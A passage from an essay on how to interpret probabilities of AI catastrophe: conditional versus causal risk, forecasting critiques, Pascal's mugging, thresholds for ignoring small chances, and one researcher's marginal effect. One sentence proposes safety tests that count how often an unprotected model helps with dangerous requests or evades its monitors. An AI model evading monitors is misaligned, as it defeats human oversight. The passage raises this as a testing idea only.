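Even with a well-defined baseline, a forecaster can answer the wrong question. "What is the chance of catastrophe if the mitigation doesn't happen?" can mean either how likely catastrophe is once we learn that the mitigation didn't happen, or how likely it would be if something prevented the mitigation. The answers differ when people decide whether to mitigate based on how dangerous the situation is.

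Suppose AI is dangerous in half of all possible worlds and harmless in the other half. Suppose also that people can tell which kind of world they live in, and they carry out the mitigation only if AI is dangerous.

| | Dangerous worlds | Harmless worlds | Average over all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with mitigation | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Risk without mitigation | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| What people do | Mitigate | Nothing | |
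| Actual risk | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |

The unconditional forecast is 0.5%. P(D|M), the chance of catastrophe given mitigation, is 1%, while P(D|not M), the chance given no mitigation, is zero, because people skip the mitigation only in harmless worlds. If something removed the mitigation from every world, half of the worlds would face a 20% risk, and the average risk would rise to 10%. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the two conditional probabilities that mitigation causes catastrophes.

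Statisticians write this last quantity as P(D|do(not M)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The "do" means that someone sets M from outside, so that its absence carries no information about the kind of world. To calculate it, a forecaster takes the risk without mitigation in each kind of world and weights it by how common that kind of world is:

P(D|do(not M)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

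The limit from the previous section doesn't hold for the causal risk in this case. That limit is the forecast divided by the chance of no mitigation, here 0.5% divided by 50%, or 1%. P(D|not M) stays within it, but the causal risk is 10%, ten times the limit. If people respond to danger as it appears, the causal risk can therefore be higher than the limit calculated from the forecast.

The example is extreme, but a weaker link between danger and mitigation has a similar effect. If people mitigate in 90% of dangerous worlds and 50% of harmless ones, P(D|not M) is about 3.3%, while the causal risk is still 10%.

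The error can also run the other way and make useless safety tests look effective. Suppose that in half of all worlds, AI companies are racing each other, which makes the risk 10% and leaves no time for tests. The other half are calm, with a risk of 1% and plenty of tests. Even if the tests do nothing, P(D|not M) is 10% and P(D|M) is 1%, because the race causes both the danger and the lack of testing.

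The Y2K comparisons have the same weakness. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the countries that depended most on technology started early. If so, the calm in countries that made few repairs is weak evidence of what would have happened in the United States without repairs. Quiggin's reply about Italy matters because Italy was similarly dependent on technology and still did little.

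Question writers can reduce the problem by giving a reason for the missing mitigation that is unrelated to the danger. For example, they might ask forecasters to estimate the risk if a court struck down a testing law on a technicality. Forecasters would then have no reason to think that AI had turned out to be safe or that politicians had stopped caring.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

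In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, only to governments using them to limit people's freedom. A government has to be able to justify such limits to the people affected, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three ways to justify a probability works here.

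The most common way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and it gets harder as events become more unusual. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no exact precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could still compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

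A forecaster without a reference class may still be able to extrapolate from a theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit Earth, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and forecasters have no physical law to extrapolate from.

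That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on a graph. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100, even after the organisers had spent months paying participants to persuade one another.

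A good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks, because accuracy scores barely penalize exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, so the errors are probably more often too high than too low.

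This argument is a strong reason not to treat 0.38% or 3% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to think the risk is low. One reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If the forecasts are worthless, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident either that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They admit in a note that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but leave those aside because the people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. But a principle about who must justify a policy doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

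### Is the no-mitigation figure less reliable than the forecast?

There are good reasons to trust estimates of the no-mitigation risk even less. A forecast for 2100 will either come true or not, although nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct. But if people carry out the mitigation, no one will find out what would have happened without it. Ozone researchers, for example, can't check their simulated world of 2065 against a real one. An estimate of the no-mitigation risk also requires a description of which efforts are missing, and two experts may interpret an incomplete description differently, as they could with the vague scenarios in the Delphi study.

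An unconditional forecast of AI catastrophe includes the risk without mitigation, so someone who says that risk can't be known can't consistently rely on the forecast. Forecasters may go by an overall impression instead of adding up the parts, but then the forecast is just as much of a guess and its assumptions are harder to see.

Unlike an estimate of the risk without mitigation, the forecast also requires a prediction of how people will respond, which can be the hardest part. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory, "I didn't think that the Montreal Protocol would work as well as it has". Someone with Stolarski's knowledge of the chemistry could have described a world of unlimited CFCs and still have forecast the real ozone layer poorly. The asteroid calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor accept is also an estimate without mitigation, because it gives the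 frequency of impacts and leaves out whether space agencies would deflect one.

This advantage is smaller for AI. Leaving out governments and safety teams removes one unknown, but the forecaster still has to judge how hard it is to control very capable systems, with no established science comparable to chemistry to help. The forecaster also can't leave people out entirely, because companies would still decide what to build and how to use it.

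One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less to the no-mitigation risk if that risk is high, because their example of the two forecasters concerns probabilities below 1%, and exaggeration is much easier to detect at higher probabilities. If events happen 2% of the time and one forecaster always says 20%, about 30 forecasts are normally enough for a rival who says 2% to get the better score. But a forecast about a world without mitigation is never scored if that world doesn't happen.

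The most useful reply is to test the parts that can be tested. Chrysler could learn what its own unrepaired plant would do without knowing the worldwide cost of the millennium bug. AI developers can likewise remove a safeguard from a model in a contained setting and count how often the model helps with a dangerous request or evades its monitors. A trial that randomly assigned people to protected or unprotected models would show the causal effect of the protection, without confusing it with the effect of safer circumstances.

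Such tests can show that a safeguard cuts a certain kind of failure from, say, 30% to 2%, but forecasters still have to rely on judgement to estimate how often a failure would grow into a catastrophe. Since the same unknown step applies with and without the safeguard, the safeguard's relative effect can be fairly well known even when both probabilities of catastrophe are not. If it prevents 14 out of 15 failures and the rest are no more likely to become catastrophes, it removes about 93% of the risk from that kind of failure, whether that risk was 10% or one in a million. Its effect in percentage points, which expected value depends on, still requires an estimate of the risk without it.

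## Which probability decides whether reducing AI risk is Pascalian?

The charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging could be about the forecast probability of catastrophe, the probability without mitigation, or how much an action would change the probability. The common reply, that forecasts of catastrophe are far too high for a Pascal's mugging, addresses only the first.

### The original mugging

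The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the case in *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless someone hands over five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in all, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

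Yudkowsky had a technical reason for choosing such a number. One standard method of assigning probabilities halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. This penalty is enough to offset some enormous promised payoffs. Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) imagines a stranger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives for five dollars. Describing the magical universe behind the offer would probably take more than 332 bits, which would put its probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the expected benefit below one life. But if the stranger offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the description is barely longer, so the penalty is far too small to offset the payoff. Expected value calculations then fail, because the sum never settles on a total as more extreme possibilities are added.

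One proposed remedy, based on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, lowers the probability further in proportion to the number of lives at stake, because very few people can decide the fate of so many. The penalty applies to the chance that one person has so much influence, not to the chance of the disaster. Someone who applied a severe enough penalty would still disbelieve the stranger after seeing the sky tear open on command. Yudkowsky found the remedy unsatisfying but saw no better one.

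*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers, as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep a promise. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal is committed to maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

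Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to cause the original problem, since it is easy to believe that such an offer has less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of being true. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he also complained that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged that a charity's enormous stakes can produce, "regardless of whether it's supposed to have a low probability". He regretted inventing the term. He thought that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes alone are no sign of a fallacy.

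### A 50% chance of hell

The writer Ozy Brennan applies that point to AI in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. When Brennan asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%. None gave a chance of one in a sextillion and then argued that the size of the future made it matter. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair. People reason about such probabilities all the time. For example, if a library gave out free ice cream one day a week and nobody could remember which day, dropping in to check would not be a Pascalian gamble.

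This answers anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is itself about as likely as the mugger's magic. But a reader who works in AI safety replied to Brennan that the charge has a better version. Even if the risk is substantial, a typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

A counterexample from April 2026 illustrates the same point. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for the victim's wallet. The chance that the stranger can do this is one in a bajillion, but the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. The victim objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

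Nobody should find that convincing. The forecast chance of hell is 50%, and so is the chance if the victim refuses to pay, yet paying is as foolish as in the original case. Paying lowers the chance of hell by only half of one in a bajillion, since the coin might have landed heads anyway.

A decision can also be sensible when the forecast is tiny. If the mission in the asteroid story failed only one time in a trillion, the forecast probability of an impact would also be one in a trillion, but launching the mission would still not be a gamble on a remote chance of preventing it.

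The no-mitigation risk is a better guide than the forecast, but it only sets an upper limit on how much risk an action can remove. If that risk is minute, so is the difference the action makes. If it is high, the action could make a large difference but may not, as with God's coin. The asteroid mission differs from the stranger's offer in how much the action changes the probability of the outcome.

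That difference has to be a net figure, because an attempt to prevent a catastrophe can also help to cause one. If a project has a 3 in a million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by 1 in a million. People in AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects make things worse, so it can be unclear whether a project raises or lowers the risk.

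### What governments can change

A defender of the common reply can answer that the story has the wrong actor. Arguments about AI risk are often about what a country or the world should do, and few people think they personally will determine humanity's fate. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, mention Pascal's wager in an essay about government policy.

Both sides of this exchange can agree that getting from "the risk is high" to "acting on it is not a mugging" requires another premise, that whoever acts can lower the risk substantially. For a single person choosing a career, that premise is too doubtful to leave unstated. It is much more plausible for the United States government, which can fund research, set rules for developers and negotiate with other countries.

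The Delphi study gives this premise some support. Its experts expected pragmatic efforts to lower the risk from misaligned AI by about 8 percentage points, which is far too large to be Pascalian. The estimate is only a judgement, and the study set a low threshold for catastrophe, but the estimate would have to be 80,000 times too high for the real reduction to be one in a million.

Still, a high forecast doesn't guarantee that governments can do much. If astronomers found a huge comet a week before it was due to hit, the risk would be close to 100% and no government could lower it. Some people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% may likewise think that no available measure would work. They would then expect less from government action than someone who forecasts 10% and thinks good laws would halve that risk.

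A low forecast doesn't show that governments can do little, either, as the example of Alice and the minister illustrated.

### Ignoring outcomes or ignoring states

The difference made may be the right probability to examine, but some theories of small probabilities don't use it. Expected-value theory doesn't need the category "Pascalian", because it treats small probabilities like any others. Under other theories, people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen's (2022) doctoral thesis in philosophy, shows that such a rule can apply to outcomes or to states of the world, and that the choice matters for AI.

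In Kosonen's example, a donor called Shivani has $10,000. Kosonen assumes that a billion dollars would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe this century, so Shivani's money would lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. The table below keeps that effect but sets the risk at 10%.

| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Her donation decides | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Just under 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
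| She donates | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Suppose Shivani ignores any probability below one in a million. If the rule applies to *outcomes*, she looks at the probability of a catastrophe, which is about 10% whether or not she donates. That is far above her threshold, so her donation counts for its full expected value, which is 0.8 lives saved if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people.

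If the rule applies to *states*, she strikes out the middle column because its probability is 1 in 10 billion. The two options are then identical, so she might as well keep her money or spend it on mosquito nets, which would almost certainly save somebody. Whether the same donation against the same 10% risk is worth making therefore depends on what the rule applies to.

The two rules also lead to different choices in the case of God's coin. Heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so someone following a rule about outcomes ignores neither and hands over the wallet. Someone following a rule about states ignores the one case in which the stranger's magic matters, and keeps the wallet. A rule about outcomes still protects people from Bostrom's mugger, because his prize of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is an improbable outcome. But anyone who thinks the stranger in the coin case is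 also a mugger needs something more like a rule about states.

Neither rule works well in its simple form. A catastrophe with a 10% chance can be divided into many specific outcomes, such as extinction between one and two o'clock on the afternoon of 4 January 2055. Each is extremely unlikely, so a person who divided the outcomes finely enough could ignore them all. A simple rule about outcomes also treats a tiny chance of saving a life as no better than no chance, even when taking that chance requires no sacrifice.

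Kosonen prefers a version called *tail discounting*. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small slice of probability at each end. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change what the rule ignores. Extinction in the near future would probably still count, even if it were very unlikely, because it isn't at either end of the ranking. There is a reasonable chance of a better future, and also of a worse one in which suffering outweighs everything good. Tail discounting also has a flaw, which Kosonen describes in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*: someone who follows it can be led through a series of trades and end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

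Rules about states have the same problem of division, because the state "her donation decides" also covers many different ways a catastrophe might happen. They can even lead someone to choose an option that is certain to be no better than another and might be worse. Kosonen illustrates this with two programmes for settling space. If neither goes ahead, humanity will last another billion years.

| | 3% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 95% chance |
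|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 2 billion years | 5 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |
| Second programme | 2 billion years | 2 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |

The first programme is clearly preferable, because it does better in the second column and equally well everywhere else. Suppose someone compares each programme with doing nothing, groups together the cases in which it brings the same gain, and ignores any group with a probability of 2% or less. For the first programme, this removes the 2% chance of lasting 5 billion years, and the average over the remaining cases is about 1.03 billion years. For the second programme, it removes only a 1% chance, and the average is about 1.04 billion. The rule therefore picks the second programme, because it leaves out the first programme's gain in the second column but counts the second programme's smaller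 gain there.

Despite these problems, Kosonen calls the argument from the small chance of making a difference the strongest of the three arguments against prioritizing the far future considered in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Kosonen's main reply is that people should consider what they can achieve together.

### The case against ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has argued that refusing every bet on a tiny probability is harder to defend than it looks. The opposing view, called *fanaticism*, is that for any tiny probability and any modest certain benefit, some prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better than the certain benefit. This is Wilkinson's definition, as quoted by Kosonen.

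One argument for fanaticism proceeds in small steps. Most people would give up a guaranteed benefit, such as saving one life, for a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives. They would presumably also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving a million, and so on. Each step multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and cuts the chance by 1% of its current value. After 1,375 steps, the chance is below one in a million. After about 3,700, it is below the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. If every step is an improvement, and if a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, then the last gamble is better than the guaranteed benefit.

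Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject part of the argument for it. They could say that at one of the steps, a thousandfold increase in the prize does not make up for a 1% cut in the chance of winning it. A sharp threshold implies this, and it looks arbitrary wherever it falls. Or they could deny that "better" is transitive, which is a strange way to use the word, and say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

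A third way out is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Then the mugger eventually can't make the prize any more valuable. But near the limit, extra lives add almost no value. Kosonen points out that, on this view, saving some very large number of people for certain would be better than almost certainly saving a larger number, however large.

Kosonen concludes that cases with tiny probabilities and vast payoffs force us to give up some principle of rationality that seems compelling. The argument by small steps means that anyone who dismisses AI risk because its probability is too small needs a theory of which small probabilities to ignore, and every such theory has drawbacks. The argument doesn't show that anyone should pay the mugger, because its premises may be less secure than the judgement that paying is absurd.

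### Thresholds and forecasts

People who would ignore small probabilities have proposed very different thresholds. The table lists the main ones as "1 in N", alongside some of the lowest well-known forecasts of AI-caused disaster.

| Threshold or forecast | 1 in N |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 263 |
| Sceptics' median in 2023, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 833 |
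| Median of the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1,136 |
| **Buffon's threshold** | **10,000** |
| **Condorcet's threshold** | **144,768** |
| Superforecasters' median in 2022, extinction by 2030 | 1,000,000 |
| **Lewis's threshold** | **1,000,000** |
| **Monton's threshold** | **2 quadrillion** |

The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000 because, by his figures, that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which sensible people don't worry about. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* sets a rough threshold at the same probability and asks readers who dismiss anything likelier as a Pascal's mugging to reconsider. The mathematician Condorcet used the difference between a man's chance of dying within a day at 47 and at 37, since nobody worries about that difference. Kosonen reports that Bradley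 Monton, who defends ignoring small probabilities today, treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold within reason.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that a probability of one in a million or more is never too small to act on. He doesn't say exactly how far below that a probability becomes Pascalian, though 1 in 10 billion seems to him reasonably so. He bases his argument on what people already do. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners are still built to fly on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for a failure that most of them will never see. Nobody considers this training Pascalian, even though skipping one session would raise the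 risk of a crash by far less than one in a million.

Lewis admits that people may be too cautious about some of these risks. But if airlines do spend too much on safety, it is too much because the costs exceed the expected benefits. That ordinary miscalculation wouldn't show that they should have refused to compare the two.

All the forecasts for 2100 exceed every threshold in the table, so someone who accepts the sceptics' forecasts and any of these thresholds can't dismiss an AI catastrophe as too improbable to consider. For extinction by 2030, the answer depends on the threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, equal to Lewis's and about two billion times Monton's. That estimate is also four years old, and a good track record is little reason to trust anyone's estimate of so small a risk.

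The figures also cover different periods. Buffon's is for one day, and a man who faced that risk every day would have a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is too high to ignore. If we spread the superforecasters' 1 in 263 evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of extinction on any given day is about 1 in 7.5 million, which is below the thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and Lewis. Lewis gives the example of crossing a road without looking, where the chance of injury each time is perhaps 8 in a million, but nobody should make a habit of it. He therefore suggests that a risk is not Pascalian if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

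More importantly, the table compares the thresholds with forecasts of catastrophe, not with how much anyone can reduce its probability. Condorcet's threshold is the most natural one to apply to mitigation because it is the only one of the four that comes from a difference between two risks. By Kosonen's figures, a billion dollars of AI safety work would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's and Lewis's thresholds but below Buffon's. Shivani's $10,000 would lower it by 1 in 10 billion, which is above only Monton's. Kosonen considers the assumptions behind both figures conservative.

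### Is the vast future the improbable part?

Some critics focus on another small probability, the chance that septillions of people will ever exist. They accept that a 10% chance of extinction is worth worrying about, but they call it Pascalian to claim that even the slightest reduction in that chance outweighs everything else because so many people might live in the future. A high risk of extinction strengthens their objection, since it makes a long future less likely.

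In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how easily counting the lives in a vast future leads to absurdity. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that supplies the pub also makes vaccines, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save the world by buying the stranger a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and a one in a million chance that, if so, the pint will help, which makes one in a quadrillion overall. But ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early for some other reason. The pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, which is well worth its price.

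An argument for AI safety that worked only with numbers like these would deserve the same suspicion, however high the forecast of catastrophe. Kosonen tests whether the argument depends on them by leaving out space settlement and digital minds, the two developments that could make the future population enormous. Shivani's $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if she spent it on mosquito nets. Spending it on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth as much if the expected number of people living more than a century from now is 25 billion. A steady population of 11 billion with 80-year lives would produce that many people in 182 years. Allowing for some risk of extinction every year, Kosonen finds that humanity's expected survival from today needs to be only 265 years.

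The objection has more force against some other causes. Humanity would have to survive for about 600 million years for asteroid detection to match the nets, and about 900,000 years for pandemic prevention to match them. AI safety does better only because Kosonen assumes that the risk from AI is larger and cheaper to reduce. If money spent on AI safety achieved a tenth as much, matching the nets would require 250 billion future people. That is about 1,800 years at the same population, which is a long time but doesn't depend on exotic assumptions.

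How long humanity can expect to last is itself in dispute. Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, but Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that the philosopher David Thorstad denies that this makes the expected number of future people very large. Wilkinson finds a reply to Thorstad persuasive. A simple model that Kosonen discusses shows what is at issue. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, both constant. The expected value of the future is then

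v(1 − r) / r

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing all of it gains only one extra century, or about 14 billion lives with a population of 11 billion, because the same risk returns in the next century. The stakes become astronomical only if the risk later falls to a much lower level and stays there, which Thorstad thinks is unlikely.

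In this model, a donation that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion saves about 1,400 lives in expectation if the risk of extinction is 0.1% a century, but only about eight if it is one in six. A higher risk makes the same reduction less valuable, as the critics say, though eight is still more than the nets would save. Someone who counted only the about 8 billion people alive today would value the donation at 0.8 lives and choose the nets. They could reach that choice by comparing expected benefits in the ordinary way, without calling AI safety a Pascal's mugging.

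## Does it matter that one person's contribution is tiny?

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, they save about 80 million lives in expectation, and few people would call their combined effort a Pascal's mugging. But each person lowers the risk by only one in a million on average. Someone thinking of joining them could accept that the danger is large and that society can reduce it, and still think it would be a Pascal's mugging to give up another career for so small a chance of preventing it.

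### Estimates of one person's effect

Published estimates of how far one person can lower the risk differ by a factor of thousands. One of the higher estimates, about 50 in a million, comes from a model that its author calls extremely naive. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety and that a field of the ideal size, 100,000 people, would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumes diminishing returns, as Shah does, so that each tenfold increase in the workforce removes the same amount of risk. Growing from one person to 100,000 takes five tenfold increases, so each removes 4 points. Adding one person to 350 is about 1/800 of a tenfold increase, and 1/800 of 4 points is 50 in a million.

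The answer depends heavily on the size of the field. A later estimate put it at about 1,100 people in 2025, and by the same formula, the next person would lower the risk by 16 in a million. The answer also depends on the size of the risk, because a risk below 20% can't fall by 20 percentage points. On the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, even if growing from 350 people to 100,000 removed all of the risk, the 351st person would lower it by only about 2 in a million.

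People also differ in how much they achieve. Another version of the model assumes that the 350 have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them produced nine-tenths of that reduction. The mean contribution is then 286 in a million, but the median is 31. A newcomer who can't yet tell which group they will be in should use the mean to calculate expected value, though they will probably achieve far less.

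A university student choosing a career reached a much lower estimate with deliberately modest assumptions. The student started from a 0.75% risk and assumed that each doubling of all the safety research ever done would remove 5% of it. A short career, ending when AGI arrives, would add the equivalent of 1.7 years' work to a total of about 15,000 years, and 70% of the student's contribution would have happened anyway. The student gave the result in dollars, but these inputs imply that the career would reduce the risk by about 2 in 100 million.

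*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* offers a guess instead of a model. It puts the chance that a campaign volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and suggests that a talented person who spends a lifetime trying to avert a global catastrophe might have a chance of success ten to a hundred times smaller.

| Estimate | Effect of one person, in millionths |
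|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, 350 people in the field | 50 |
| Diminishing returns, 1,100 people in the field | 16 |
| 10,000 people together remove one percentage point | 1 (average) |
| Guess based on campaign volunteers | 0.001 to 1 |
| Student's career | 0.02 |

None of these figures is based on a measurement of how much safety work lowers the risk, which is the most important number. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would dismiss some of the figures but not others. Even the student's estimate implies saving about 150 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, so it isn't negligible in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

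### If everyone refuses

Suppose each of the 10,000 people ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000. Each could lower the risk by only one in a million, whatever the others did, so nobody contributes, and the risk stays one percentage point higher than it could have been. If they care about saving lives, they would all have preferred that everyone contribute, so their rule has failed by their own standards even though each of them followed it correctly.

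*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* briefly makes this argument, saying that any one person has a low chance of preventing extinction from AI, but it can't be right that nobody should try. *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging* adds that, under a probability threshold, one person might have to reject a project that a group of 100 should take on, because the group's chance of success is about 100 times as high.

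The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) listed ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in moral mathematics. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million. Parfit imagines engineers who ignore every risk of that size. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance a day of failing and causing a catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. In Parfit's view, a small chance matters when the stakes are very high or when people take it many times.

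Building inspections are like the pilots' training in this way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that one sloppy inspection rarely leads to a collapse, but thorough inspections together keep collapses rare.

Kosonen turns this into an objection to any rule that ignores small chances of making a difference. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are 5 million defence systems, each of which costs a little to use and has an independent 1 in 2 million chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. But if every operator ignores chances below one in a million, none of the systems fires and the asteroid hits. Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas, in which people who each do better by a theory's standards together do worse by those same standards.

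Kosonen suggests that people would have to consider whether the group has a large enough chance of making a difference to escape the dilemma. A billion dollars of AI safety spending would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, and Shivani's $10,000 is one of the 100,000 equal donations that add up to it. Under Condorcet's and Lewis's thresholds, the group could spend the billion, but no donor could give a share of it.

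In the original mugging, even if a vast number of people meet the same mugger, the chance that any of them gets the promised happy days stays minute, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. The asteroid's operators are in a better position because their systems succeed or fail independently. AI safety lies somewhere between the two. Thousands of researchers could all fail for the same reason, for example if none of the methods they are trying can control a highly capable system. If there were only a 1% chance that their whole approach could work, hiring more researchers could never raise the chance of success above 1%, though even 1% would be far too high to call Pascalian.

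### The comparison with voting

Voting is the most familiar case of a tiny chance of changing something large. Parfit assumes that one vote in a large, closely contested state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would bring the average American a net benefit worth $100. For the 200 million Americans at the time, the vote would be worth $200 in total, in expectation. It is worth casting if the trouble of voting is equivalent to losing less than $200.

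In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, as of just before it was held. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if it was necessary. The chance of deciding the election was highest, at about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

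Ord's general argument, described in the blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), is that the chance of one vote deciding an election can't be much smaller than one divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The argument applies to elections with a single national count and assumes that the probability of different vote shares has one peak. Suppose there are a million voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. That 10% is spread over about 500,000 winning vote totals. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the underdog's narrowest wins are the most likely, so each close result has a probability of at least 10% divided by 500,000, or 1 in 5 million. In a country ten times as large, the chance of deciding the election would be a tenth as high, but the result would affect ten times as many people.

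A rule against acting on chances below one in a million would forbid voting to influence the result of almost any large national election. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the rule. But some people vote out of duty or to do their part, without considering the odds, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that acting on such odds is reasonable.

Sceptics also reply that a vote takes an hour and a seat belt takes a second, while a career takes decades. One of them accepted the estimate of 50 in a million but still thought it Pascalian to spend a whole career on work with a 99.995% chance of making no difference to the outcome. The sceptic did not object to spending some time on AI safety alongside other work.

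AI safety work compares less favourably with voting when measured per hour. A full career lasts about 80,000 hours, so if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 50 in a million, each hour contributes about 1 in 1.6 billion. An hour spent voting in the 2008 US presidential election had an average chance of 1 in 60 million of changing the result, which is about 27 times as high. AI safety compares well only because a catastrophe would be so much worse than electing the wrong president.

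But devoting a career to a small chance of making a difference can be a bad decision without being Pascalian, just as an airline can spend too much on safety. The sacrifice may also be smaller than 80,000 hours. Safety researchers earn salaries and may enjoy their work, so they give up only the difference between this career and the next best one. That difference could be considerable for someone who would otherwise have cured patients or given large sums to charity.

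Some people want to be fairly sure that their life's work did some good. They could choose a career with more certain benefits and give a tenth of their income to AI safety. That preference is hard to call irrational, but it concerns how they want their own lives to go, and it doesn't show that AI safety work isn't worth doing.

### Choosing for oneself

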